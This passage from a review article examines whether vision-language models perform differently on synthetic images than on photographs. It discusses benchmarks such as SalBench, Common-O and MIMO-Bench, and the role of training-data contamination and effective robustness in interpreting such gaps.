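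The results are hard to interpret. On MathReal and MathVision-Wild, some models scored higher on the photographs than on the clean originals. But two small open models lost 12.3 and 14.2 points on the photographs when Fan and colleagues tested them on 175 MathReal problems. RealForm keeps the question out of the image, so a loss can be attributed to the figure's appearance.

#### What kind of gap this is

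RealForm covers charts, diagrams and mathematical figures. The filters removed questions about natural photographs, so the results don't show whether a rendered kitchen is easier to understand than a real one. The gap on the real captures is negative because the clean image is also the digital one. The test measures how photographing a drawing affects performance, and replacing a photographed scene with a render could have a quite different effect.

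### What the strictest design leaves unmatched

A figure can become harder to read even when its pixels are preserved. In RealForm, some images are stored sideways or upside down. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 21.8 points on these and 7.3 on upright ones. Its overall loss was 13.1 points, which implies that about 40% of the images were turned. The team chose the mix of rotations and text sizes to resemble photographs that users had taken for MathReal. A different mix would give a different gap, and using only upright images would nearly halve this model's loss. Rotation doesn't explain the whole gap, since every open model also lost between 4.6 and 9.1 points on upright images.

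The filters also affect the size of the gap. One removed upright images that were as easy to read as the clean figure, which increases the average loss. Another removed images in which the necessary information was unreadable, which reduces it. In a manually checked sample of the remaining images, 96% were readable. A model that scored 90% on the clean figures would lose 3.6 points if it got the unreadable 4% wrong. This matters little for a model that loses 12 points, but it could explain much of the loss of the strongest closed models.

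A model's training data may also favour the clean figures. These come from public benchmarks, some of them several years old, so a model may have seen them, or even their answers, during training, whereas the composited images are new. A model that had memorised some of the clean figures would do better on them and appear to lose more when they were placed on paper, even if it could read paper and screens equally well. Newly drawn figures would remove this advantage, and comparing the loss on new and old figures would show how large it was.

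## Do current models find generated images harder or easier?

Whether generated images are harder depends on the model and the task. Results differed even among tests that matched the content of their images. Figures on paper or screens were harder than clean ones, while newer generated pictures of cultural facts were about as easy as photographs. Results also differ across four benchmarks that contain both kinds of image without matching them. Photographs were harder in SalBench, 3D renders were harder in Common-O, and pictures from an image generator were slightly harder in a test on Montreal street scenes. In MIMO-Bench, the newest of the four and the only one with models from 2026, some models did much better on generated pictures and others did a little worse.

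### Finding the odd one out

SalBench, a test by Dahou and colleagues, has 2,514 drawings of 7 × 7 grids in which one item differs in colour, orientation or size. It also has 2,001 photographs, covering nearly 400 types of object, that show one odd object among several of the same general kind. The model has to name the feature or features that make the odd item stand out.

Of the 18 models that answered without worked examples, 17 did better on the grids. In the Qwen2-VL family, the gap widened as the models got larger:

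| Model | Photographs (F1) | Grids (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-1.5B | 19.2 | 26.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.5 | 55.7 | −23.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 41.6 | 88.8 | −47.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.2 | 86.7 | −38.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 24.5 | 16.3 | +8.2 |

LLaVA 1.6 is the exception, but its score on the grids is almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "colour" (16.2), so its positive gap probably shows only that it could not do the task.

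The scoring accounts for part of the other gaps. A model that ignored the image and always listed every feature would score 50 on the grids. On the photographs it would score at least 33, judging by how often each feature sets the odd object apart (colour in 84% of photographs, texture in 33%, shape in 26%, size in 19% and orientation in 8%). GPT-4o scored 39 points above this baseline on the grids and at most 15 above it on the photographs. Measured against the baseline, its gap shrinks from −42 to about −24, but photographs remain harder.

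The difficulty of the grids also depends on their settings. GPT-4o recognised size as the odd feature 93.3% of the time when the odd item's area was less than 0.3 times or more than 3 times that of the others, but only 36.8% of the time when the ratio was between 0.5 and 1.5. A version of SalBench with only subtle differences in size could well have a much smaller gap.

In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues called VLMs "blind" after testing them on simple shapes. *What's in Common?* reports that models lagged far behind people at tasks such as deciding whether two circles overlap. Those tests included no photographs for comparison, and their results are now out of date. By 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash could correctly answer about nine in ten counting questions about CLEVR's rendered shapes.

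### Finding the objects that two scenes share

Common-O, the benchmark in *What's in Common?*, shows a model two images and a list of objects. The model has to pick out the objects that appear in both. Of the 10,586 image pairs, 45% are photographs and 55% are renders from Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. For the photographs, the researchers placed up to seven objects on a blanket, a counter or the floor and took pictures with phones. For the renders, a program placed 3D models of objects in random positions and captured each scene from four camera angles.

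GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout did best, with 35% on the whole test. The renders were generally harder than the photographs, although the text does not include the size of the difference. The gap was small for weak models, as it must be when a model gets almost everything wrong. PerceptionLM-3B, for example, scored 1.0% overall, so its gap could be at most about 2.3 points, even if all its correct answers had been on photographs.

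For stronger models, the scoring probably magnifies the gap, because an answer counts only if the whole list is correct. Suppose a model judges each of seven objects independently, with 90% accuracy in photographs and 85% in renders. It would get 48% of the lists right for photographs and 32% for renders, so a five-point gap in recognising objects becomes a 16-point gap in the score.

The two halves may also differ in wording. The answer options for rendered scenes include odd labels, such as "cast iron" for a pan and "mallard (fake duck)" for a toy. Four of the researchers checked 100 sampled questions and agreed on 84%, but that figure covers photographs and renders together, so it does not show whether people also found the renders harder.

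The same team built a harder set, Common-O Complex, from renders with eight to 16 objects, and no model scored above about 1% on it. This result doesn't measure the gap between synthetic and real images, because there are no photographs with as many objects to compare.

### Describing a street as people do

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) measured how closely VLMs agree with people on questions that often have no single correct answer. The test has 50 photographs of Montreal streets and 50 street scenes generated by Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. Twelve residents from seven community organisations filled in 230 forms covering 30 topics, from seating and vegetation to the overall impression of the place. Seven VLMs then filled in the same form.

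Where only one answer was allowed, a model scored a point for matching the majority. Where several were allowed, its score was the number of labels it shared with the human consensus, divided by the number of labels in either list. Average scores ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet.

Every model agreed with people less on the generated scenes. Mushkani calls the difference modest and says that it is small compared with the differences between topics. Average scores were close to zero for sustainability, public amenities and cultural elements, and between 0.39 and 0.47 for the easiest topics. The revised version of the study, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, leaves out single-answer questions on which most people chose "not applicable". Every model still did better on the photographs. (The revision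 calls the generated scenes "renders", although they came from the same text-to-image model.)

The agreement among seven models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all saw the same 100 images. If the 50 generated scenes happened to be harder to describe, every model would do worse on them. Mushkani noticed that some generated scenes show idealised plazas with plenty of seating, while the photographs show ordinary residential streets.

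The human answers could also contribute to the gap. Each image had one to three annotators, and the consensus kept any label that at least half of them chose, so with two annotators it kept every label that either person picked. The published reliability scores are broken down by topic, not by whether the image was real or generated, so they do not show whether annotators agreed less about the generated scenes.

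### MIMO-Bench: crowded scenes

Mundra and colleagues built MIMO-Bench from scenes with many objects of the same kind. On average, the object being asked about appears with about 48 others of its category. The photographs come from SA-1B, a large collection published by Meta, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the synthetic images. The test has 3,402 multiple-choice questions about attributes, such as the colour of a particular plant pot, and 400 counting questions.

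The table shows accuracy on the attribute questions. The last two columns show how far each model fell short of people.

| | Photographs | Generated images | Gap | Behind people on photographs | Behind people on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3% | 85.7% | +3.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (low effort) | 45.5% | 73.0% | −27.5 | 43.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low effort) | 46.5% | 71.8% | −25.3 | 42.8 | 13.9 |
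| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 47.2% | +1.9 | 40.2 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 52.8% | 49.8% | +3.0 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 50.3% | 41.7% | +8.6 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.7% | 47.0% | +0.7 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6% | 50.6% | −12.0 | 50.7 | 35.1 |

Mundra and colleagues tested 22 models, counting GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Twelve did better on the generated images and ten on the photographs. Without the two Gemini 3 models, the average gap is −0.5 points, so there is no general tendency in either direction.

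The gap also depends on the task. On the counting questions, which give partial credit for near misses, 18 of the 22 models did better on the generated images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.3 on photographs and 56.1 on generated images, a gap of 18.8 points, although on attribute questions it scored 1.9 points higher on photographs. GPT-5 at medium effort did better at counting in photographs, scoring 51.5 against 47.5 on generated images. People scored 87.7 on photographs and 89.6 on generated images.

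#### Adjusting for people

If people also find one set of images harder, part of a model's gap may simply reflect the difficulty of the questions. One way to allow for this is to subtract the human gap:

human-adjusted gap = model's gap − people's gap

Subtracting the human gap of 3.6 leaves GPT-5 with a gap of −0.6 (3.0 − 3.6), so it fell short of people by almost the same amount on both kinds of image. Gemini 3.5 Flash's gap becomes −31.1 (−27.5 − 3.6). The generated images were much easier for this model but slightly harder for people. GLM-4.5V's gap is still positive after the adjustment, at +5.0.

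The human scores come from only six people, who answered questions about 150 objects in total. If half of those objects were in photographs and each object counted as one independent observation, the human gap of 3.6 points would have a standard error of about five points. The data therefore can't show whether people found the photographs easier. This uncertainty matters for GPT-5, whose gap is just as small, but the uncertainty is far too small to explain Gemini 3.5 Flash's result.

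#### Checks on the Gemini result

In a small pilot by Mundra and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear advantage on images it had generated itself. It scored 47.7%, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5, 47.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 45.1% for InternVL3.5-241B. The pilot does not cover the two Gemini 3 models, which belong to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The team also tested whether the answer options could explain the Gemini 3 models' high scores. Replacing the options, reordering them or deliberately biasing them changed the scores on generated images by at most three points. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of attribute scored 34.3% on both real and generated images, so that strategy does not explain the gap either. Mundra and colleagues treat the high scores as an unexplained anomaly, not as evidence of real ability.

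#### What the checks leave open

The two sets of images still differ in several ways, including size. The photographs measure about 2500 × 1500 pixels and the generated images 1024 × 1024. The team had asked for 2000 × 1500, but the generator returned its default size. When the team cropped each image to a 768 × 768 window around the target, average accuracy across 13 open models rose from 39.5% to 48.2%. The crop enlarges the target relative to the image but also removes other objects, so the gain is not due to size alone.

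The photographs mostly show outdoor scenes and the generated images indoor ones, so the questions concern different objects. That could affect scores considerably. Models got 78.0% of questions about a pillow's colour wrong, but only 26.2% of questions about its type. Their error rate was 36.8% on questions about two-wheelers and between 55% and 68% for most other categories.

People also wrote a separate description to identify the target in each image, and some descriptions are hard to follow. One identifies a woman by how close she is to another person. It identifies that person by how close they are to a third, who is near a trolley. When the team marked the target with a box or an outline instead, accuracy rose by 15.5 points on average.

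These differences could make one set harder overall, but they don't explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 27.5 points on images where GPT-5 lost three. Both models got the same pictures and questions, so something about the pictures must affect the two models differently.

### Why might generated images be easier or harder?

#### They can show their content very plainly

An image generator starts from a description and tends to put everything in it in plain view, whereas someone photographing a street doesn't arrange the scene to suit a caption. The prompts for MIMO-Bench encouraged this. One for a kitchen scene asked for objects "LARGE enough to see their shape and color clearly" and for colours that were easy to tell apart.

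*BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that plainness affects models. It tests models that score how well an image and a text match. The test was built from photographs, their captions and slightly altered captions. A text-to-image model generated four pictures for each altered caption. People then chose the best picture or rejected all four, and in a second round they removed ambiguous cases. The two rounds removed 61% of the material, leaving 2,933 sets of two images and two captions.

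Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, analysed the 359 sets in which the two captions use the same words in a different arrangement. For each caption, a model had to choose between the photograph and the generated picture:

| Model | Correct when the photograph was right | Correct when the generated picture was right |
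|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.5% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 10.9% | 97.8% |

Guessing would score 50% in both columns, and always choosing the generated picture would score 0% and 100%. The largest model almost always chooses the generated picture.

The bias nearly disappears when the model has one image and must choose between the two captions. SigLIP 2 was then right 73.3% of the time for photographs and 77.7% for generated pictures. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives these similarity scores:

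| | Photograph | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Caption of the photograph | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Caption of the generated picture | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The model scores the correct caption higher for each image. But it scores the generated picture higher than the photograph for both captions, so it chooses the generated picture even when given the photograph's caption.

Miranda and colleagues attribute this to the generated images often showing the things in their captions more clearly than the photographs do. The bias shrank when they compared pieces of each caption with crops of the image. SigLIP 2's accuracy on the photographs' captions rose from 23.1% to 37.1%, while its accuracy on the generated images' captions barely changed, from 91.9% to 90.5%.

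Recognising which picture is synthetic is not enough to pass the test. In the earlier paper, Miranda and colleagues trained two detectors that identified every generated image correctly. When used to match images with captions, the detectors got at most 26.4% of the sets completely right, against 16.7% for guessing.

The bias in similarity scores can't directly explain the results on MIMO-Bench, where each question is about a single image, so the model never compares a photograph with a generated picture. Plain, prominent objects could still make the questions easier, but this would help all models to some extent, so it doesn't explain why only a few gained so much.

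#### They can show unusual things

Generated images can also be harder if they contain unusual things. Common-O suggests this is one reason its renders were difficult. Its objects had odd proportions because the rendering program capped every object's size to prevent overlap. The paper did not check whether the same objects would be easier at normal sizes on ordinary tables.

GPT-4o did much worse on Luo and colleagues' generated pictures that showed an unlikely answer than on those that showed the expected one. Both sets came from image generators, so synthetic origin does not explain the difference.

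#### Photographs can be cluttered

The number of irrelevant objects, or distractors, does not account for SalBench's gap between photographs and grids. GPT-4o's score on the photographs fell from 47.0 with fewer than seven distractors to 41.6 with more than 25, but it scored 89.2 on the grids, which have 48 distractors each.

Variety is a more plausible cause than quantity. The items on a grid are nearly identical except for the odd one, which differs in a single feature. In 47% of the photographs, the odd object differs in colour and at least one other way, and the model has to name every difference.

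Most models did better on MIMO-Bench when Mundra and colleagues greyed out the distracting objects, so clutter makes the test harder. It doesn't necessarily make the photographs harder than the generated images, which are also crowded because the prompts asked for dense scenes.

#### Models train on different images

The mix of images in a model's training data could explain why models react differently to the same pictures. Miranda and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in BiVLC, where they compared versions of the same CLIP model on the full test. A version trained further on photographs and their captions chose the right image for 72.8% of the photographs' captions and 90.9% of the generated pictures' captions. Another version, trained further on a mix that included edited images as deliberately wrong answers, scored 80.3% on both, though its overall accuracy was slightly lower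 than the first version's.

Training on similar pictures does not always help. Dahou and colleagues trained four models on a million grids of web icons in which one icon differed in colour, orientation or size. The models scored only about 16 to 19 on SalBench's grids, roughly what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

Google has not published a list of the images it trained the Gemini 3 models on, so training exposure remains a conjecture. Training on many generated indoor scenes could produce a gap like the one on MIMO-Bench. A direct test would ask the same questions about photographs of similar rooms at the same resolution. If the Gemini 3 models did equally well on those, their advantage would come from the type of scene and not from the images being generated.

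## Does a gap show a failure to generalise?

For a model that does worse on renders than on photographs, the argument from the gap to a failure to generalise goes like this:

1. The model has never trained on renders.
2. The task is the same in both tests, apart from the source of the images.
3. The model is less accurate on the renders.
4. Therefore, the model fails to generalise from photographs to renders.

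A gap can show a failure to generalise only if it is positive, meaning the model did better on real images than on synthetic ones. GPT-4o's gap of −42 on the grids of shapes can't show this, because the model did better on the drawings. Even with a positive gap, the conclusion depends on the training data and on how well the two tests match. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models trained on the web have never trained on renders.

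### Has the model never trained on such images?

In older experiments on domain generalisation, such as the tests on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the experimenters deliberately left the test domain out of training. Nobody chooses a domain to leave out when a model trains on hundreds of millions of web images. Outsiders usually can't check what the model was trained on either, because most leading VLMs are closed or release only their weights (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *OODBench*).

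When developers do publish their training data, it includes many synthetic images. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training set for VLMs with 24 million samples. The set includes 70,000 CLEVR images with about 700,000 questions and answers, another 70,000 images from a spin-off called CLEVR-Math, and half a million images from a collection of synthetic charts. It also includes 8,488 images from "oodvqa" and 8,000 from "sketchyvqa", two collections from a benchmark for evaluating the safety of VLMs. If a VLM trained on FineVision does badly on CLEVR, the reason is not that rendered cubes and spheres are new to it.

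### Training without sketches and paintings

The most direct test of how much this matters used CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web to score how well an image matches a text. It recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier models trained mostly on photographs, and many researchers took this as a sign that it generalises well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP does well on such pictures because it trained on many of them.

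#### Sorting the web images

They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, in a version without near-duplicates that has about 200 million images. One annotator sorted 19,000 of these into three groups:

- Natural images keep their fine texture. Most are photographs.
- Renditions have flat or simplified textures. Most are sketches, paintings or graphics.
- Ambiguous images mix the two, fit neither description or consist mainly of text.

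The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept the other 6,000 for tuning and testing. It set a high confidence threshold, so that 98% of the images each classifier accepted from the tuning set belonged to its group. At that threshold, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the tuning set. Running them on all 200 million images produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

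The 16 million renditions are 7.9% of the web images. The team treats that figure as a minimum, and the real share is probably much higher. With less strict settings, the classifiers marked 13.9% of the web images as renditions, and the annotator had labelled 4,978 of the 19,000 images (26%) as renditions. In ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that was standard before web-scale training, the strict classifiers marked only 0.4% of images as renditions.

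#### The result

Mayilvahanan's team trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The models then had to name the object in each test image by picking the class name that best matched the image. The test images came from existing collections, from which the classifiers had removed images of the wrong kind. For example, 101 of 1,000 images checked by hand in a collection of supposed paintings were natural images.

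| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% | +21.9 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | −1.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% | −3.5 |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% | −2.6 |

The model trained on random web images had almost no gap, and anyone who didn't know its training data might conclude that it generalised from photographs to drawings. Without clear renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The same network, tested on the same images, had a gap of +21.9 or −2.6 depending on its training data.

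The model trained only on natural images was slightly better on natural test images than the one trained on random web images, so its low score on renditions is not because it is a worse model overall. Replacing 13 million of its natural training images with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on natural images by less than a point.

The model generalised to some extent. The rendition tests have at least 200 classes each, so guessing would score at most 0.5%, but the model scored 17.8%. Models that had trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

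#### How far the result extends

The models are small by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of a commercial VLM. But the pattern was stable over the range the team could test, from 4 million to 57 million training images. On most of the rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on random web images.

The team did not control which objects appear in each set. If people on the web draw some objects more often than they photograph them, removing the drawings also removes examples of those objects, and part of the loss would come from that rather than from the missing style.

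The definition of "natural" is a more serious limit for the synthetic-to-real gap. The annotator sorted images by texture, so high-quality renders counted as natural along with photographs. The simulated phone pictures in RealityBench would probably count as natural too, and LAION-Natural may contain many renders like them. The experiment therefore shows how much CLIP depends on having seen sketches, paintings and flat graphics, but not how a model trained only on camera images would cope with photorealistic simulation. Such a model might lose much less accuracy, because realistic renders keep the textures that sketches lack.

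### Copies of test images are a different problem

Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish domain contamination, here the presence of other renditions in the training data, from sample contamination, the presence of copies or near-copies of the test images. Removing the copies does not remove the other renditions. An earlier study by several of the same researchers deleted the LAION images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP trained on the rest still did well. The team later ran its new classifiers on that pruned collection and found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images, about 12 million, were renditions.

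Developers who clean their training data usually look for copies. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that removed 0.19% of a training set because of overlap with 62 tests. Wiedmann and colleagues compared training images with the images of 66 tests and flagged 1.0% of FineVision and 2.2% to 3.1% of three older training sets. When they retrained a small VLM without the flagged images, its average score on 11 tests fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the older sets. A training set "decontaminated" in this way may still contain other images in the style of the test.

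Copies and domain contamination also have opposite effects on the gap. Copies of photographic test images in the training data raise a model's score on those photographs, which widens the gap between them and newly made renders. If the copies added three points, a gap of +5 would be only +2 without them. Training on other renders raises the score on renders, which narrows the gap and can hide a failure to generalise.

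### Is the task otherwise the same?

The argument that a gap shows a failure to generalise assumes that only the images change, while the right answer to a question about given content stays the same. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the distribution of answers for a given input, P(Y|X), does not. Comparisons between separate benchmarks usually break this assumption. A poor prompt alone can lower a VLM's accuracy by 37%, according to *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), whose tests include simple synthetic shapes.

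Even when the content and the prompt match, a gap doesn't show a failure to generalise if the synthetic image lacks the information needed to answer. People can check this by answering the questions themselves, or by training a model on the same kind of image and seeing how high it can score. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used the second check in *LAION-C*, with photographs distorted in six unusual ways. They took a model that scored low on some of the distortions and trained it further on other photographs with the same distortions.

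| Distortion | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures stuck over the image | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Image rebuilt from small tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Image broken into bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The higher scores show that the distorted images still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects, so the low scores came from the model. Li's team warns that the retrained model probably learned some tricks that only work for these distortions. Its scores therefore show how much information the images contain, not how well an ordinary model should be expected to do. Researchers could run the same check on renders by training a model further on similar ones. If the model then reached its score on photographs, missing information would not explain the original gap.

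### Is the drop bigger than expected?

A model that is better at a task usually does better on both photographs and renders, and the size of its gap changes with its overall ability. Effective robustness is a measure designed to separate the two. It is the accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy one would expect from the model's score on the ordinary test:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted test − β(accuracy on ordinary test)

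The function β comes from a group of reference models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, describe the standard way to fit it. On many pairs of tests, the accuracies of different models lie close to a straight line after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). So the researcher fits a line:

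logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference models give w = 1 and b = −1.39. A model's odds of being right on a render are then a quarter of its odds on a photograph. A model that scores 80% on photographs has odds of 4 to 1, so its expected odds on renders are 1 to 1, or 50%.

| Invented model | Photographs | Renders | Gap | Expected on renders | Effective robustness |
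|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | +30 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 69% | +21 | 69% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 40% | +20 | 27% | +13 |

Models B and C have almost the same gap, but C scores 13 points higher on renders than expected from its score on photographs, while B scores exactly as expected. Model A has the largest gap of the three but is no less robust than B.

Effective robustness does not show why a model does better than expected. Model C might have learned something general about objects, or it might have trained on renders. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on web images had much higher effective robustness on renditions than one trained only on natural images, which scored much closer to ordinary ImageNet classifiers on this measure, so the extra robustness came largely from domain contamination.

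#### The choice of ordinary test

Shi and colleagues dispute the usual practice of using one ordinary test for models with different training data. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when a YFCC test was used instead. A model does relatively badly on an ordinary test that differs from its training data, so the formula predicts a lower score for it on the shifted test, and its actual score looks good by comparison.

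Their solution is to predict the shifted score from two ordinary tests, one for each training set. For models trained on LAION images, this reduced average effective robustness over four shifted tests from 6.0 points to zero, so the models' accuracy on images like their own training data accounted for the apparent extra robustness. On a test of renditions, the share of the variation in accuracy explained by the ordinary scores rose from 22% to 98%.

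This fix requires full knowledge of every model's training data. Shi's team acknowledges that it therefore can't be applied directly to models whose data are private. Most of the VLMs that people use are in this group.

#### Effective robustness for VLMs

The method also needs a clear relationship between the two scores, which doesn't always exist for VLMs. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked 18 open VLMs whether certain objects were present in photographs. Some questions were about random objects, such as a fork in a living room. Others were about objects that the scene suggests but does not always contain, such as a remote control. The models' ranking by error on random objects was almost unrelated to their ranking by how often they reported suggested objects that weren't there (Spearman's ρ = −0.15). If the ordinary score doesn't predict the shifted score,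 β gives every model about the same expected score, and effective robustness is roughly the raw score on the shifted test minus a constant.

All of these images were photographs, so the result concerns a change in the questions, not in the image source. It still suggests that researchers should plot the two scores and check for a trend before calculating effective robustness for a set of VLMs.

Mohammad and Younis suggest predicting failures from their causes instead. They use an image editor to erase an object from a photograph but leave the things that usually appear with it, and measure how much more often the model wrongly reports that object than an unrelated absent one. The predicted error is this extra error multiplied by the share of misleading questions in a new test, plus the model's ordinary error. On new photographs from two collections, where 80% of the questions were misleading,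 choosing a model by predicted error gave an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for choosing by ordinary error. The method did not help on a third collection, COCO. An equivalent approach to the synthetic-to-real gap would measure how much a model relies on particular features of photographs, such as texture, and predict how much worse it would do on renders that lack them.

A simpler way to control for ability is to compare models that have the same ordinary score. Their expected scores on the shifted test are then also the same, so any difference in their actual scores is a difference in effective robustness. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models whose ordinary accuracy was within 1% of each other. In every pair, the model whose reasoning steps matched the images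 better lost 4–7% less on the shifted tests, though the study covers only eight models on three benchmarks. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar control to language models, removing the effect of the ordinary score before comparing their results on different shifted tests.

### Does a small gap show good generalisation?

The reverse argument is that a model generalises well if it does equally well on real images and renders in the same task, despite never having trained on renders. This argument is even more vulnerable to domain contamination. The CLIP model trained on random web images had a gap of only −2.6, but its good score on renditions depended largely on the renditions in its training data.

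Li and colleagues make the same point about ImageNet-C, a well-known test that uses photographs with added blur, noise and other damage. If a model solves the test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test is not really outside its training data. Li's team searched a public collection of web images and easily found pictures with similar damage.

LAION-C uses six distortions, including the tiles, stickers and bent lines described above, designed so that web images would not already cover them. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-C was about 70 from the web images and ImageNet-C was about 40. Models also did worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that its images are unfamiliar, because a test can be hard for other reasons.

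The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions. This is much better evidence of generalisation than a small gap on CLEVR would be, because the models are unlikely to have trained on many images distorted in these ways. However, the task was to recognise 16 broad kinds of object, not to answer questions about a scene.

A gap close to zero can also hide many changed answers, if about as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found such changes when they tested 13 VLMs on images damaged in 19 ways. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. In other cases a model kept its answer but was less sure of it. The test questions were chosen because damage affects the models'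 predictions, so the results can't show how common such changes are in general. Reporting the number of changed answers alongside the gap would reveal changes that cancel out.

### What a gap can show when the training data are secret

The table shows how to interpret a study's result when the content, prompt and answer options match across the synthetic and real images, and people find both sets equally easy. The interpretation depends on whether the model trained on similar renders.

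| | The model trained on many similar renders | The model never trained on renders |
|---|---|---|
| **Much worse on renders** | It learned too little from the renders it saw | It fails to generalise to renders |
| **About as good on renders** | Its score may come from that training | It generalises well to renders |

Outsiders can see which row a commercial VLM belongs in but not which column. A large positive gap is still useful to anyone who plans to use the model on such images, because the model handles these renders badly in either case. But only one of the two explanations is a failure to generalise. A small gap is less informative, because the model may not have needed to generalise. The same is true of a large negative gap, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash's on the crowded scenes of MIMO-Bench.

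Outsiders can gather evidence for some explanations over others by searching public web collections for images like those in the test, as Li and colleagues did. If such images are common there, a model trained on the web has probably seen them. A failed search is weaker evidence that the model has not seen such images, because developers also buy or generate training data that never appear on the web.

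Lin and colleagues try to identify unfamiliar images without knowing the training data. They argue that captions mostly describe the main objects in a picture, so models learn less about background objects and objects in unusual forms. They used models similar to CLIP to find objects that matched an image only weakly, and people checked the selection. Their test, OODBench, has about 40,000 yes/no questions, and ten VLMs did notably worse on it than on ordinary images. But an object can match an image weakly because it is small, blurred or partly hidden, so the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and ordinary difficulty. It doesn't show that the models had never trained on such objects.

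### An experiment that would support the stronger claim

To show that a VLM fails to generalise to renders, researchers would have to control what it trains on. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) does this for concepts. Many VLMs connect a vision model to a language model through a small network called an adapter. The experiment leaves some concepts, such as zebras, out of the adapter's training data, then tests whether the finished VLM recognises them. It uses only concepts that the vision model and the language model each already know. It also replaces the usual vision model, CLIP, with one trained only on images, because CLIP has already learned to connect pictures with words. The finished VLM fails on the concepts left out of the adapter's training.

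The same design could hold out renders instead of zebras:

1. Collect training images that contain no renders, and train a VLM on them, including its vision model.
2. Train a second VLM in the same way on the same number of images, with some of the photographs replaced by renders of similar content.
3. Test both on photographs and renders that show the same scenes, with the same questions.
4. Compare the two gaps.

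If the VLM trained without renders had a gap of +20 and the one trained with them had a gap of +3, the missing renders would account for 17 points. The other three would have another cause, such as the renders being slightly harder to read. The second VLM also shows that a model of this size can learn to answer questions about the renders, so it serves the same purpose as the further training in LAION-C.

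The hard part is keeping renders out of the vision model's training data. Wiedmann and colleagues trained a small VLM in about 20 hours on 32 graphics processors, so training it twice is practical. But its vision model, SigLIP 2, had already been trained on web images, so it would have seen renders even if CLEVR and the synthetic charts were removed from FineVision. Training a vision model from scratch takes more compute but is still feasible for a university group. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 processor-hours to train about 28 CLIP models.

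LAION-Natural would not be a suitable training set, because it may contain realistic renders. Mayilvahanan's team expects its method to work for other domains if people can label a small set of examples, but that could be hard for photorealistic renders, which are designed to look like photographs. It might be easier to train only on photographs whose origin is known, for example from archives that predate realistic computer graphics. Archive photographs would differ from modern ones in other ways, so the second VLM would have to be trained on the same archives with renders added.

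## Does training on generated images carry over to photographs?

When researchers train a model themselves, they know which images they trained it on, so a training experiment is a more direct test of generalisation than the gap of a finished commercial VLM. The usual experiment takes an existing model, trains it further on synthetic images and measures its accuracy on photographs before and after:

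gain = accuracy on photographs after training − accuracy on photographs before

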